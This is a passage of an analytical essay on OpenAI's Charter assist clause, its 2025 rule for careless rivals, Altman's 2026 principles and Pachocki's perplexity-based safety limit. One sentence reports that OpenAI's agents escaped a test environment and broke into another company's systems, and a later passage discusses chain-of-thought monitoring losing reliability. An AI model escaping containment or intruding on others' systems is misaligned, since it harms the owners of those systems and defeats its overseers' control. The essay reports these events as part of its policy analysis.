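| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, by his personal judgment | Already built |

The first row allows for the panel's median estimate of an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100. All these figures are for AGI built by anyone, so the chance that a particular rival builds it first would be lower. A constant yearly chance probably doesn't fit Legg's forecast, since he has predicted roughly the same date for more than a decade. He might have given less than 37 percent at the end of 2025 and much more by the end of 2026.

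Whether the condition has been met can depend as much on the definition of AGI as on who is forecasting. The Charter's wording can be read to cover only work done on a computer, or to include jobs like plumbing and childcare. Someone using the narrower reading might reasonably have thought in late 2026 that several companies were within two years of AGI. To think the same under the broader reading, they would also need to expect very rapid progress in robotics.

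On the available evidence, the two-year condition was probably not met for any rival before September 2026, at least in the view of most forecasters. The claim that it was met for AGI in general is easier to defend if one accepts Anthropic's timeline and a definition of AGI limited to computer work. The March post was right that OpenAI's public statements are in tension with its promise, but it did not show that OpenAI had broken that promise.

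If Brockman is right about Astra, the clause failed in a different way. AGI would have arrived around September 2026, so OpenAI would have been two years from it in September 2024. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra. If any of those models was close to Astra's level, its developer would also have been about two years from AGI in late 2024, and OpenAI is not known to have considered helping any of them then. Altman's forecasts from that winter don't suggest that he thought AGI was so near.

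According to Fortune (2026), Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted, which would explain why nobody noticed. The two-year condition in the Charter he helped write makes most sense if AGI arrives in a single moment.

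## 2024 to 2026: from assisting a leader to shared limits

In the Charter, OpenAI planned for a careful rival that might reach AGI first, but not for a careless one. On April 15, 2025, it added a rule about careless rivals to the Preparedness Framework, its policy that ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. By the end of 2026, its leaders were proposing a different way to handle the race, with every leading company accepting the same limits.

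### A rule for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, and it promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

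OpenAI also reserved the right to do less if a rival did much less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this

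The argument for the rule is that strict safeguards achieve little when a criminal can use someone else's model. The weaker the rival's safeguards, the stronger this argument is. Suppose an attacker tries both models, and each has an independent chance of giving dangerous help. If the rival's model always helps, nothing OpenAI does makes a difference. But if the rival's model helps half the time and OpenAI's helps 1 percent of the time, the attacker succeeds 50.5 percent of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that its model helps 40 percent of the time, it is still more careful than the rival, but the attacker now succeeds 70 percent of the time. The third condition by itself would therefore allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot, and preventing that depends mostly on the first condition.

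Like the assist clause, this rule makes OpenAI's conduct depend on a rival's. But the Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing so that a careful leader doesn't have to rush, while the 2025 rule allows it to keep competing and become somewhat less careful itself. That is a limited version of what the Charter warned about, and OpenAI knew it, since it wrote that the third condition was there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune (2025) reported that the line about rivals still drew criticism.

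The newer rule is much easier to apply because outsiders can test a rival's released product, but can only forecast the rival's chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI also specified who decides. A group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Charter sets out no comparable process for the assist clause.

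### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In 2019 OpenAI set up its for-profit company so that the Charter's aims came before investors' profits. It reorganized that company in 2025 after a dispute over whether the nonprofit would keep control of it.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* defended nonprofit control. It argued that OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, the document that created the nonprofit, define its legal purpose, and that building AGI is only one way of pursuing that purpose. It quoted Brockman as once saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it," an idea the Charter also includes.

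OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it made after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, whose directors normally have to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But the attorneys general let this go ahead on the condition that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

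That helps a board that wants to honour the assist clause, because it could treat stepping aside as a safety decision and ignore the cost to shareholders. But the mission is a single sentence about AGI benefiting humanity, and the Charter sets out how OpenAI intends to carry it out. Directors could sincerely disagree about whether helping a rival or staying ahead of it serves the mission.

Musk's lawsuit might have clarified what legal force OpenAI's early promises had. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block the restructuring, but indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. A charitable trust legally binds the people who run it to use a gift for its stated purpose.

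When the judge sent the case to trial in January 2026, she wrote that Musk claimed to have donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. She called these "purposes consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The lower-case "charter" probably means the incorporation papers. The 2018 Charter promises neither, and its publishing provision weighs against open source.

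The trial began on April 27, 2026, according to Local News Matters. Musk wanted money, a reversal of the reorganization, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Because that was the first question on the verdict form, the jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

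So the court did not decide whether the Charter binds OpenAI. A win for Musk probably wouldn't have settled that question either, because the agreement he alleged dated from OpenAI's founding, more than two years before the Charter, and did not concern helping rivals.

### The principles of April 2026

While the parties were preparing for trial, Altman published *Our principles*, dated April 26, 2026. It covers much of the same ground as the Charter, but it has no assist clause and no publishing provision:

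| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration of power, and leave key decisions to democratic processes rather than AI laboratories alone |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity, with conflicts of interest kept to a minimum | The mission, but no fiduciary duty and nothing on conflicts of interest |
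| Resources | Expects to need "substantial resources" | Defends buying huge amounts of computing power and building data centers around the world |
| Race | Warns of a late race with too little time for safety | No warning |
| Rivals | Stop competing with a careful leader and assist it | Expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
| Leadership | Must be at the cutting edge | No such requirement |
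| Publishing | Expects to publish less for safety and security reasons | Nothing on research, but a promise to be open about changes to its principles |
| Timing | "Uncertain" | A "very impactful phase" ahead, with no dates |

The passage on "other AGI efforts" comes closest to replacing the assist clause. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This implies that OpenAI might delay its own work, which the Charter never proposed. But it would then continue that work, whereas under the assist clause it would drop its project to help someone else's. Altman also wrote "expect" where the Charter has "commit," and he gave no trigger comparable to the two-year condition.

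He promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change," and cited the release of GPT-2 as an example of how the company's thinking had developed. He did not explain why the race warning and the assist clause were missing from the new list. He also did not mention the Charter, so it was unclear whether the new list replaced the old one or added to it.

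OpenAI had not, however, deleted the assist clause in April. On August 16, 2026, the Charter page still contained the race warning, the assist clause and the publishing provision, and OpenAI still introduced them as "the principles we use." The two essays on slowing down that its leaders published that November do not mention the Charter either. OpenAI therefore seems to have neglected the promise rather than withdrawn it, and a critic can still hold the company to it.

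### The September turn

OpenAI had proposed limits on all developers before, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that they could agree to cap how much frontier AI improves each year. The agreement would be backed by a new international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. In November 2025 OpenAI encouraged laboratories to share safety research and adopt common standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*.

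The idea became more urgent in September 2026. Early that month Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" and called for voluntary slowdowns, according to Business Today's *No one is prepared for the consequences*. Days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to cooperate on slowing the development of the most powerful models. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Altman agreed about the danger but did not offer to give way to Amodei's company, the one that readers of the Charter had most often suggested OpenAI should help.

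Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported Altman's fuller account of his position. He wrote that pacing meant moving more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but not stopping. He thought older policies such as the Preparedness Framework had concentrated on the release of finished models, and that companies now needed to pay more attention to what happens during training. As an example, he revealed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case," an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Only that May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

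OpenAI was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a common safety framework. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the work had begun several weeks earlier but gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. That summer, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release Astra's immediate successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

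The pause is better evidence than any essay that OpenAI would give something up for safety, because OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. But it was dealing with problems in its own systems, not responding to a rival's lead, and it was soon competing again. By November 19 it had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*.

### A limit based on perplexity

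A shared limit requires a common way of measuring AI. On November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed basing this measurement partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a slightly different form of the loss that OpenAI plotted for GPT-4 in 2023.

Before each token, which is a word or a piece of one, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

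log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

A lower log-perplexity is better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do, a log-perplexity of *L* means that the model gave the right token a probability of *e*^(−*L*) on (geometric) average. OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
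|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These improvements look small for such large differences in what the models can do. Pachocki conceded that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. He argued that the measure tracks the general ability from which new skills emerge, including skills nobody has thought to test. He was particularly worried that, as soon as 2027, AI might find many improvements to its own basic training faster than researchers could learn to supervise the results.

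He wanted developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they would have to achieve before crossing it. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable as models improve. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out that he set neither a number nor a date for the first limit. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 was a forecast, not a proposed ceiling.

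Comparing scores between companies is difficult, an objection Microsoft's AI chief also raised. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies also train on different data, so a test on OpenAI's code may still favour OpenAI's models.

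More seriously, perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Zvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go far below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have built nearly everything they released by late 2025 without breaking the agreement.

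Pachocki listed this weakness himself, which is why he wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. He also acknowledged that nobody knows how low the score can go, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, the score will change less but each small change will matter more, so negotiators would have to distinguish between increasingly close scores. Perplexity may be useful as one measure among several, but it would make a poor limit on its own.

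### Why a shared limit is not the assist clause

On November 30 Altman and Brockman made Pachocki's proposal company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and wanted developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models.

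In 2026 Altman and Brockman also rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner." The assist clause is based on the assumption that there will be a single winner, and is meant to ensure that the winner is careful. In 2018 Brockman was willing to lose the race if that kept it safe. By 2026 he and Altman wanted several companies to keep competing under common standards, both commercially and on behalf of their countries. This is close to the cooperation that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

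OpenAI had a good reason to move away from backing a single winner. Giving its staff and computers to the leading company could put that company far ahead of everyone else. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid unduly concentrating power, and helping the leader could break that promise. Altman had written in September that no single laboratory should accumulate outsized power, however well it behaved.

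The model of a race by Armstrong and colleagues helps to show the practical difference. In the earlier example of a hostile race, OpenAI is 0.2 behind the leader, which can therefore choose a safety level of only 0.2. Now suppose that all the companies agree never to let safety fall below 0.6. OpenAI can no longer win by going lower, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.8 and still finish first. The chances of disaster are then:

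| Position of a third company | No cooperation | OpenAI stops competing | Everyone keeps to a minimum of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 behind the leader | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.25 behind the leader | 80% | 75% | 20% |

Unlike stepping aside, the shared minimum works equally well in both cases. (Assisting can still be better if the third company is far behind and OpenAI gives the leader enough help.) A shared minimum also avoids the assist clause's hardest judgments, such as which company is ahead.

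All of this depends on every company taking part. Suppose the third company, which is 0.25 behind the leader, refuses to sign. Even if the leader lowers its safety to the minimum of 0.6, the third company can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35. If it does, the company that ignored the agreement wins the race, and the chance of disaster is over 65 percent. That is still slightly better than with no cooperation, but the companies that signed would hardly consider it a success.

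Trump's objection to slowing down is roughly that it would let China get ahead, and Chinese competition already exists. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Altman accepted that OpenAI would most need governments' help with international coordination, though he thought American laboratories should first do what they could by themselves.

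Competition law is another obstacle. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat an agreement among the biggest laboratories to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption, but Lehane and Altman thought companies could start without one. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, suspected that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. A fixed ceiling would instead give companies that are behind time to catch up, but large companies can more easily afford expensive audits and safety tests.

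It is also unclear whether OpenAI has committed itself to anything. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*. He has a point, because Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first threshold, and their limits can rise as confidence in safety grows. Altman, in his own post that day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

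But they did write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. If OpenAI meant that, it would have to stop when it couldn't build superintelligence safely, even with no careful rival to hand over to. The Charter has no promise that strong. As with the assist clause, though, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had to stop, unless its competitors agreed on a standard and let outsiders check it.

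OpenAI would also give up less under the proposal than under the assist clause. A shared limit slows everyone, so OpenAI keeps its place, products and investors. The proposal therefore serves OpenAI's interests more than the Charter's promise did, but it is probably also more likely to happen. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause, which OpenAI made alone, had come at "a real competitive cost to OpenAI." No other company had publicly accepted a limit by the time their essay appeared. Exame stressed that Pachocki's proposal was neither an agreement nor a rule in force, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* doubted that Anthropic and the developers of downloadable models would necessarily accept a cap based on perplexity.

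### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has become more open in some ways since 2024, though not always for the reasons the Charter gives. In spring 2025 it announced plans for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Today Headline's *OpenAI to build open AI model as it faces competition from Meta* linked the plan to competition from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2023 Sutskever had given competition as the main reason for the opposite choice, keeping GPT-4's details secret. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

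In the summer of 2026 OpenAI also signed a letter with Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others to ask policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. News Anyway saw a tension between OpenAI's support for openness and its own proprietary models. That is fair for OpenAI's most capable models, but it overlooks the two open-weight models the company had released a year earlier. The letter is also in slight tension with the limits OpenAI proposed that November, although they are compatible if the limits apply to how capable a model may be, regardless of who can download it.

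In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that others might contain errors. The Charter did not foresee this kind of publishing, in which a laboratory shares what its model discovers but not the model. It helps mathematicians much more than it helps anyone trying to build a similar system.

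It also makes a simple count of OpenAI's publications almost meaningless. By that measure, October 2026 would look extraordinarily open even if OpenAI never explained how it trained the model. OpenAI's disclosures about its methods are a better test of the Charter's forecast, and it mostly disclosed less about them after GPT-3, at least until the perplexity figures of November.

Altman called those figures the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and several outside researchers were grateful for them. One researcher at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that OpenAI had recently published "an absolutely incredible amount of data." Hindustan Times reported that no comparable figures were available from other laboratories.

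Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for common safety measures mattered more. In 2018 OpenAI had expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, but here they led it to publish something it would normally keep secret. The Charter did allow for this in the second half of its publishing provision, on sharing safety and standards research.

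It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep publishing the figures. Altman and Brockman wrote only that OpenAI had "decided to publish our perplexity progress over time," which could mean the graph Pachocki had already released or a regular series that includes future models.
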